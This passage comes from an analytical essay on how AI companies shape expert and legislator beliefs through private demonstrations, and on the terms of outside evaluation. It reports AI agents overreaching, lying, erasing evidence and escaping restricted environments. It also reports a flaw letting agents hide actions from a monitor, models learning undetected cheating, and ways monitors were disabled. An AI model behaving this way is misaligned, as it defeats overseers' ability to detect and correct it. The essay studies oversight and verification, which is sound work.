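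With no investigation, the judge acquits. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so in three out of seven cases when he is innocent. It then points to guilt 60% of the time (30% + 70% × 3/7). Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge's belief in guilt is 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

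She has made no error of reasoning. Her beliefs are right on average, since she is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the rest. But her verdicts are no more accurate than if she had heard nothing. She would have been right 70% of the time if she had acquitted everybody. With the investigation, the figure is the same, because all of her acquittals (40% of cases) and half of her convictions (30% of cases) are correct.

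In a private briefing, the judge might be a legislator who will back a bill if she thinks it at least 50% likely that a system is dangerous. A company that wants the bill can choose a test that flags every dangerous system and many harmless ones. A company that opposes it can choose a test that nearly every system passes. Either could truthfully promise to show her the full results. Real companies have less freedom to design tests than the prosecutor in the model, but unlike him, they can leave out a bad result. The remedy is to let the legislator, or someone who works for her, choose the tests, which is possible for a limited time during hands-on access but not during a staged demonstration.

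### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

All these models assume that a guest keeps listening to other people. Daniel Ellsberg, an American defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, thought that access to secrets makes people stop listening. In late 1968 he was advising Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government and receive clearances far above top secret. Ellsberg had held such clearances and told Kissinger what to expect, in a speech he recounts in his memoir *Secrets*. *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (Mother Jones, 2010) reprints the speech.

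Ellsberg said Kissinger would first feel exhilarated by so much new information. Almost at once, he would also feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without it. That would last about two weeks. Then he would get used to the secrets and start to think everyone without them was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn how much the secrets left out and how often they were wrong. By then he would find it very hard to learn from anyone who lacked a clearance, because he would keep asking himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said people find this exercise so exhausting that they eventually stop listening. He had seen it happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

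The question Ellsberg describes is reasonable. An expert who has seen a new model should give less weight to a colleague's guess about what it can do. But the colleague may know much more about labour markets, warfare or the history of failed technologies, and none of that knowledge depends on having seen the model. It is a mistake to discount everything the colleague says because they haven't seen it. This mistake does the most harm in the first months, before the expert has had time to notice that the secret evidence is sometimes wrong.

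Private access to AI can create similar conditions. The Microsoft researchers who tested GPT-4 in secret could discuss it only with one another, so their most informed critics had seen the same things they had. In an interview hosted by the National Security Archive, Ellsberg says that people with clearances have often spent a lifetime proving they can keep secrets, and that being trusted this way becomes part of their identity. Guests at a private AI briefing have a milder reason to value the company's trust if they hope to be invited back.

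Ellsberg's warning may not apply to many people given private access. Outside the Beltway's *Daniel Ellsberg Wants More Leaks* largely agrees with him but notes that most people with clearances see very little secret information, and almost none see the kind he saw. A writer who tests a model for two weeks before its launch is in a similar position to most clearance holders, and the public soon gets the model too. The warning applies better to embedded evaluators and long-term advisers, who may spend months with evidence that nobody else will see. Ellsberg's warning is also one man's account of himself and his colleagues, so experiments on how people weigh secret information are a better guide to how common the problem is.

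### Fear as a lobbying strategy

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about what he called appropriate fears of AI. He described the technology as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture is when an industry or firm bends regulation to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

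Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post, on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts. Fortune (2026) reports that another investor, Gavin Baker, said on the same podcast that people he trusted had told him Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the company might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic". Baker's story is hearsay about a private conversation, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

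Sacks was complaining about Clark's public essay, but his argument applies with more force to private demonstrations. Anyone can answer a public essay. When a company frightens a legislator privately, the startups that the resulting law would affect are usually not present, and they may never learn which evidence they would need to rebut.

Anthropic rejects the charge. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei rebutted the claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's views, while LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei's statement, as quoted by Market Briefs, listed "speaking honestly about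 risks and benefits" among the company's aims. Clark had also argued in the essay that AI companies should be open about what they are building and should listen to people's worries, which seems inconsistent with a plan that depends on secrecy.

Neither side can settle the matter by citing the other's motives. Sacks has interests of his own, as an investor who objects to rules that burden startups, and a company can profit from a warning that is true. A listener needs to know how likely the company would be to give the same warning if the danger were small. Suppose it would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real. If it would also warn 80% of the time when there was no danger, because fear is good for business, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and the listener has learned almost nothing. If it would give a false warning only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9. Sacks in effect puts the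 rate of false warnings high and Anthropic puts it low, and a listener cannot tell which of them is right from the text of a warning.

Costly behaviour is better evidence of what a company believes. A company that keeps a valuable model off the market gives up sales, which it would be less willing to do if it did not believe its own warning. This counts in Anthropic's favour in the case of Mythos Preview. A sceptic can answer that the announcement brought Anthropic publicity and that the company kept large customers supplied in the meantime, so the cost is hard to estimate from outside.

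### Claims that outsiders could not check

The announcement of Mythos Preview also shows how hard it can be to verify a company's claims. Almost all the flaws behind Anthropic's claims were still unpatched, so the public could examine only a handful. To a sceptic, this looks much like Dye's model, because the company has a respectable reason to withhold details and readers cannot tell what else it might be withholding.

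The hashes that Anthropic published of its secret reports are a partial answer, because they make some of the concealment in Milgrom's model detectable. If Anthropic never releases a document that matches one of the hashes, anyone can see that something is missing. But the hashes don't cover evidence that Anthropic never hashed, such as attempts that found nothing or flaws that turned out to be trivial, and they don't help a legislator who must vote before the reports come out. The sceptics' complaint about these claims held only until outsiders could check them, and what happened then matters more than how the announcement looked in April.

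### The comparison with tobacco

A company can also influence experts by supporting their work. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares how large technology companies fund academic research with how cigarette makers did. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to work closely with the people who protect public health, although they had already acknowledged internally what the evidence showed.

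The tobacco companies then set up a research council with distinguished scientists on its advisory board. By 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to subjects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge of the grants, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, the jury saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

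Selective funding works like selective disclosure, but it acts before the research is done. If the industry could decide which scientists had the money to produce results, it did not have to falsify or hide any. Abdalla and Abdalla identify four things that tobacco companies gained from funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over the universities' decisions, influence over what individual scientists studied, and a way to find sympathetic academics. They argue that technology companies' money can have the same effects. For example, they found that all but one of the ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The remaining workshop featured heads of AI at big banks.

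Their paper is about money, but access to an unreleased model can work in the same way. Scientists who study frontier models need access that only a few companies can provide, and a company can withdraw it without giving a reason. Without ever asking for favourable results, the company can invite back the people whose questions it likes, and in time those people will be the best-informed outsiders.

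Abdalla and Abdalla admit the analogy is imperfect and that they chose it partly to exploit readers' disgust at tobacco money. They do not claim that technology companies set out to corrupt research. Only lawsuits revealed what the tobacco companies had intended, and nobody has comparable documents from the technology companies. Mohamed Abdalla did not think Google had a malicious plan, according to the New Statesman. He objected to the process because a bad one can do harm later under different leaders, even if its results are good today.

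Some differences also favour the AI companies. Tobacco companies denied a danger that independent scientists had already found using evidence anyone could collect. AI companies often hold the evidence about frontier models, so refusing all contact would leave outside researchers with older models and less to study. Abdalla and Abdalla nevertheless favour separating researchers from industry, or at least severely limiting the ties, and they regard disclosure of a conflict of interest as a sign of a problem rather than a cure for it. Their position is stricter than that of most critics of private briefings, and adopting it would rule out much of the current outside testing.

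### Reassuring briefings

The tobacco companies used their influence to reassure people, while Sacks accuses Anthropic of frightening them. Both fit the critics' theory, because it is about companies' interests, and those can favor either alarm or reassurance. A company has reason to make its models look powerful when it is raising money or hoping for rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and reason to make them look safe when it wants permission to release one. Someone who discounts an alarming demonstration because the company chose it should discount a reassuring one for the same reason.

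A reassuring demonstration selected by a company can be even less informative than an alarming one. Suppose that good safeguards block 99% of attempts to misuse a model and poor ones block 80%, and that a visiting official thinks the two equally likely. If the company makes ten attempts and shows her only one that was blocked, she learns almost nothing, because even poor safeguards will almost always block at least one of the ten. If she chose ten attempts herself and all were blocked, her confidence that the safeguards are good would rise from 50% to about 89%. A single attempt that got through would lower it from 50% to about 5%. A company that wants to reassure people honestly should therefore let them try to break the safeguards and report every attempt that succeeds.

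Some testimony from inside the companies suggests that they reassure the public too much. Jacob Coxon says that senior people at AI companies speak more mildly to the press than in private. If he is right, the public has been hearing less alarm than insiders feel. That is hard to reconcile with a strategy of fear-mongering, although a company could still use stronger language with legislators than with reporters.

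The theory that companies use private access to persuade experts can explain both alarming and reassuring briefings, so it risks fitting any outcome. Critics can avoid this by stating in advance which message a company's interests favour for a given audience, and then checking what the company showed. If companies regularly volunteered results that hurt them with the people they were trying to win over, that would count against the theory.

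## The case for access on published terms

Many people who test AI models for a living agree with the critics that companies select what outsiders see, but they still want access, provided that they may publish their conclusions and readers can see the limits of what they examined. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote covered by Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that without outside evaluators, companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside access changes little if the company still chooses the tests and edits the results.

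Published terms also help the public judge how much weight to give an expert's endorsement. If a company can block an unfavourable report, readers will see either praise or nothing, so praise is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if readers know the evaluator was free to publish criticism.

### What the evaluators ask for

Evaluators want to agree on a scope in advance so that readers can tell whether an evaluator looked for a problem and found nothing, or never looked for it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating which risk a test addresses and what kind of user it represents. A model may be safe with ordinary users but still give dangerous help to a skilled attacker, and readers cannot tell from the word "passed" alone which kind of user the test imitated.

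In November 2026 Apollo Research published principles for embedded evaluations, which centre on claims that could turn out to be false and on public reports about those claims, according to its *About Apollo*. Its assessment at OpenAI covers four claims, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. They are that training did not encourage subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims depend on one another. If Apollo cannot confirm that such reasoning is detectable, a clean record of internal use is less reassuring, because the models may have made attempts that nobody noticed.

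Evaluators also want to choose their own methods, which requires more than a chance to question the finished model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* (October 2026) sets out what it needs and divides the work into three parts: whether a developer's models misbehave, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much they speed up the developer's own research. On misbehaviour, METR wants to study a company's internal incidents and find out whether training is suppressing evidence of something worse.

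Evaluators cannot answer that last question from the finished model alone. Suppose a company penalises a model in training whenever a monitor detects cheating. The model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect, and it could behave equally well in a final test either way. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need earlier versions and training records, or would need to repeat part of the training without the penalty. METR therefore asks for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo Research likewise wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

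Of all the terms of access, evaluators and companies have disagreed most over who controls the conclusions. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with a note that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. OpenAI had given METR a good deal to work with, including the model's raw chain of thought, but it may also have asked for changes to the post, and the note lets readers take that possibility into account. Control of the conclusions also includes the right not to reach one. Apollo Research lists among its results from February 2026 that it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which makes it harder to mistake its involvement for approval.

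Everyone in this debate accepts some redaction. The Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency, but according to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, it would still let evaluators withhold test questions about weapons and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Attackers could misuse this material, and developers could end up training new models on the questions. The reformers demand that evaluators mark what is missing. In Dye's model, a company can stay silent about a bad result because its audience cannot tell whether it ran the test. A mark showing that the company had removed a result would tell the audience that it had. Companies also have honest reasons to redact, so a mark doesn't prove that the result was bad, but a company loses more trust when its audience can see that something is missing.

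Talking freely to staff helps outsiders discover what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, the Nightingale founder who criticised OpenAI's programme, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a document only if she knows or suspects it exists, and an engineer who works on the system every day may mention it in passing.

The last demand is for openness about payment. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its money comes mainly from philanthropy, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company under review. For evaluators without rich donors, an article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator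 depends on a fee from the company it is judging.

A common fund would not solve the problem of access, since each company would still decide whom to admit. Evaluators also have their own interests. Apollo sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents, and may find more customers if people think such agents need watching. METR's donors pay it to study severe risks, which gives it some reason to keep finding them. These interests do not make either organisation's findings wrong, but readers should know about them for the same reason they should know about a company's.

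Several bodies have tried to turn such demands into standards. METR (2025) mentions one called AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments to confirm their safety claims, add an independent method or bring in expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves companies much discretion over when to use them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that can withstand deception. Knowing the level would keep readers from mistaking a short visit for a thorough audit. The paper also finds that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

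### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the leading companies appeared to accept most of these terms. Amodei said outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised employee-like access on 12 September, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI also said companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

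These statements left many details open. The one-page White House Accord, which the companies signed at the end of the month, left out how independent evaluation should work. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty would see or how it would report. Evaluators published a letter asking for, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

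On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, according to one of the sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

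The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But with new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

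These answers settle less than they seem to. Anthropic's own statement confirms that it wanted the power to approve newcomers, and Faculty was a newcomer. OpenAI's statement does not specify what counts as confidential, and another of Reuters' sources pointed out that an evaluator may need information a company regards as a trade secret to judge a risk. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such evidence deserves more weight than the anonymous accounts of the talks, which were still changing from week to week.

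A review published on 22 October shows the terms of access before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had escorts on site and used devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not reveal what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

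OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The assessments differ considerably, as the details quoted in thezvi make clear.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
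| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; both sides intend a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Critics mainly complained that this was not the access Altman had promised. They objected that assessors could interview only staff whom OpenAI had approved in advance, and that nobody could read its internal messages. Mowshowitz added that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its scope for METR was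 narrower than METR's own proposal, which called for a broad survey of misbehaviour.

Some of the harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had in some way shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he had seen auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. The researchers had direct knowledge of how OpenAI dealt with evaluators, though people who have just lost their jobs may also judge their former employer harshly. The dismissals, whether or not they were justified, may make other employees more careful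 about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships and would share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking key safety claims. She was answering a different complaint, because a company can give assessors everything they need for a narrow question and still break a promise to let them look around like employees.

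The critics are right about the promise, and Mowshowitz is right that the agreements are worth having. Apollo's terms are better than the summer review's in one respect, since Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The agreements came in the same week that California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control, as ITPro reports. An embedded assessor has to rely on an agreement that the company helped to write and, unlike a court, cannot order the company to produce documents.

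### What Apollo may repeat from conversations

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement, its staff may not publish what they learn by talking to people at OpenAI unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days. If Apollo found logs showing the gap, it could publish the finding. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer had said. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not report the engineer's remark.

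The rule has some sensible purposes. Employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team, and a casual remark may sound like an official admission once it is in print. A formal statement also commits the company. If OpenAI attests that a monitor ran without interruption and someone later proves otherwise, it cannot dismiss the claim as one engineer's mistake.

The drawback is that OpenAI decides whether Apollo can use some of its best leads. OpenAI also learns what employees have been telling Apollo, and in a small team it may easily guess who said it. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who is not on the approved list, so someone who wants to raise a concern discreetly would do better to go elsewhere.

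Readers can still learn something from a refusal. Suppose OpenAI would decline to confirm 10% of harmless remarks and 70% of damaging ones. The likelihood ratio is 7, so a reader who initially saw a 20% chance of something damaging should raise it to 64% after hearing of a refusal. But if OpenAI declined nine requests in ten whatever the subject, she would learn nothing from a refusal. The company therefore gains from refusing often, and Apollo could counter this by publishing how many requests it made and how many OpenAI refused.

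### METR's study of four developers

METR's study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 is the best example so far of strong conclusions drawn from private evidence on fairly good terms. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR says the companies had no editorial control over the public report. Because the study covered four companies, no single company's choice of evidence could determine the result.

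METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

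METR estimated the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used agents. In MirrorCode, one of the benchmarks, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they completed some tasks that would take a person weeks. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

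The evidence about motive was less clear. METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests, and rated each for overreach and deceptiveness. An agent overreached if it knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deceptive behaviour included lying to users and erasing evidence. METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely did such things to finish the task or appear to finish it. However, it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

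METR also tested whether the companies would catch an agent that misbehaved. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. The researcher could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes. An AI agent has to do most of its difficult thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it, so METR concluded that current models would have great difficulty defeating the monitoring.

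This conclusion depends heavily on facts that the public cannot check. METR says that the companies' most capable models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, based on non-public information about how the companies built them. It also relies on the companies' statements that they did not deliberately train the reasoning to look readable. The information about how the models were built is better evidence, because an engineer at METR can use a model's design to work out how much it can compute between one written word and the next. METR mainly has to trust a company's statement about what it did not do, unless an outsider can inspect the training records.

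METR considers the study better than reviews of a single model at its release because it can repeat the study periodically. It ran a second one between August and October 2026. Repetition is especially valuable here because a claim about what models cannot do unless they write things down can become false when a company changes the design. If the insiders who spoke to Axios in November are right that the newest internal models give deceptive explanations, the monitors may already be less reliable than they were in March.

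The study's published terms do not remove every reason for doubt, because good terms can stop a company from editing a report but can do little about an evaluator's wish to be invited back. The companies took part voluntarily and can refuse next time. METR and Redwood, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, admitted to Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report, though they stood by its findings.

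### Checking private evidence without publishing it

Outsiders can check some private claims without anyone publishing the underlying data. The simplest way is to let them draw a random sample. Suppose a company says that fewer than 1% of its agents' sessions involve serious misbehaviour. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 sessions would contain no such cases only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). An evaluator who finds none can therefore report with some confidence that the rate is below 1%.

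Such a sample will probably miss very rare events. If one session in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing the problem. Readers also have to trust that the evaluator can recognise misbehaviour and that she drew from the complete record. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. A model might also alter the records itself, and METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

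Companies can make changes to a log detectable by linking its entries with hashes, the short strings that Anthropic used to commit itself to its secret reports on software flaws. Each new entry includes a hash of the one before it, and the company publishes the latest hash every day. If anyone deletes or alters an old entry, the recomputed hashes will not match the published ones. Matching hashes therefore show that nobody has changed the record since publication, though some events may never have been recorded.

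When the evaluator and the developer both have something to hide, double-blind evaluation keeps each side's secret from the other, which sampling cannot do. The evaluator does not want the developer to see her test questions, because the developer could train the model on them and some may themselves be dangerous. The developer does not want the evaluator to copy the model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran a pilot of this method in August 2026.

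One way for an evaluator to test a developer's model is in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The two sides first agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may reveal, such as a single score. The developer then sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the agreed result, with a digital signature that lets each side check that the agreed program produced it.

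If the hardware is sound, this proves that a particular file got a certain score on questions that the test did not reveal to its developer. The agreed program can also fix the number of attempts, so the company cannot run the test ten times and report the best result. The test does not prove that the file is the model the company uses internally or sells. The developer could publish a hash of the file for an embedded evaluator to compare with a hash of the model in use. Whether the questions measure the right thing also remains a matter of trust. The evaluator may learn less about the model than she would from a normal test, because a single score does not show how the model failed or whether it realised it was being tested.

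Secret briefings are harder to verify, because they often leave the guest with an impression and no data. But the guest can still commit to predictions. Before the briefing, she writes down her probabilities for certain public events, such as an independent laboratory confirming a stated ability within six months. Afterwards, she writes down new probabilities for the same events. She adds a long random string to each list, publishes a hash of each, and reveals the lists when the six months are over. Without the random strings, anyone could try every percentage from 0 to 100 and find the one that matches.

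A scoring rule can then show whether the briefing made her more accurate. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose she moves from 30% to 80%. If the event happens, her score falls from 0.49 to 0.04, which is an improvement because lower scores are better. If it does not happen, her score rises from 0.09 to 0.64. The rule also rewards honesty. If she really believes that the chance is q and writes down p, the score she should expect is

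q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what she writes, so she gets the best expected score by setting p equal to q. A single prediction proves little because she may be lucky, but a score averaged over many guests and events would show whether briefings improve forecasts. A comparison group of similar experts who forecast the same events without a briefing would help separate the briefing's effect from the effect of ordinary news.

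The hash proves only that the guest made her predictions before she knew the outcomes. She could publish dozens of hashes and later reveal only the accurate predictions, so she has to say in advance how many lists she has hashed and promise to reveal all of them. Someone other than the company should also choose the events to predict, because a guest who has heard the release date and the benchmark scores could predict both almost perfectly and still misjudge how dangerous the model is.

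## Do private demonstrations and briefings change beliefs?

No controlled study of private AI demonstrations to experts appears to exist. Nobody seems to have published guests' forecasts from before and after such a session, or compared them with the forecasts of similar people who did not attend. Researchers have, however, measured how beliefs respond to public arguments about AI risk, to hypothetical test results and to the outcome of a real experiment. People who attended private sessions have also described them to reporters, but usually there is no record of what they believed beforehand.

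Published accounts of private demonstrations probably include too many people who changed their minds, because a guest who leaves unimpressed has little to tell a reporter. Fear is also a poor measure of how much someone's beliefs changed. A legislator who was already fairly sure that a model could break into a bank may still be frightened when he watches one do it, though he has learned little.

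### How far experts said they would move

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons. It asked the same questions of 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to Wish Pittsburgh's reprint of a TIME article.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. When the institute asked the experts to suppose that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, their median estimate rose to 1.5%.

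An expert who gave both of those answers must have thought such a model unlikely. Her overall estimate has to be an average of the risk with such a model and the risk without one, weighted by how probable she finds each case. Even if she saw no risk without such a model, she could have given it at most a 20% chance (0.3/1.5). The participants' forecast dates fit this. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them.

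This is good evidence in favor of private access. The experts' estimates depended on a fact about AI models that most of them had wrong by at least five years. Anyone who had run the test on an early copy of o3 could have corrected them. But the survey measured what experts said they would think, and people may not react to real news as they predict.

The answers also show how much a truthful briefing can mislead by omission. When the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies had adopted safeguards against jailbreaking and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An expert who heard only about the capability would therefore estimate the risk to be about three times as high as one who also heard about the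 precautions.

### How far they moved after a real result

The same institute later recorded how experts responded to the result of a real experiment. In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a randomised trial with 153 novices. They had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with all the materials but few instructions. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several language models from that summer, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was how many people in each group completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

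*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that most forecasters expected language models to help much more with wet lab work than they did. The 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made their predictions before the results were in. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with language models to succeed. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

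Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. They estimated the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Nearly half of these people did not change their forecasts at all, even though the result surprised most of them. Stubbornness may explain some of this, but there were also good reasons not to change. The success rates amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, which is little evidence for a forecast about the whole world. The trial tested novices, while a real attack might involve trained people, and the models of 2028 will be better than those of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper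 on the trial, also reports that step-by-step measures of progress showed effects of the models that a count of complete successes missed.

The virologists misjudged the results despite their knowledge of the field. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the group with language models to succeed, while the superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the differences noisy. Still, a company that wants an accurate judgement of its evidence might do well to invite a few skilled forecasters alongside the specialists.

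The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together. The middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey, a 200-fold range, and was much narrower in the second. By then the forecasters had seen both the trial results and one another's forecasts, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the agreement.

This is the nearest measured parallel to a briefing on internal evidence, because experts recorded their priors and then learned a specific result. But they heard a complete result from researchers with no model to sell, and they did not watch a staged demonstration. A live demonstration might have had more effect because it is vivid, or less because the guests would distrust the host.

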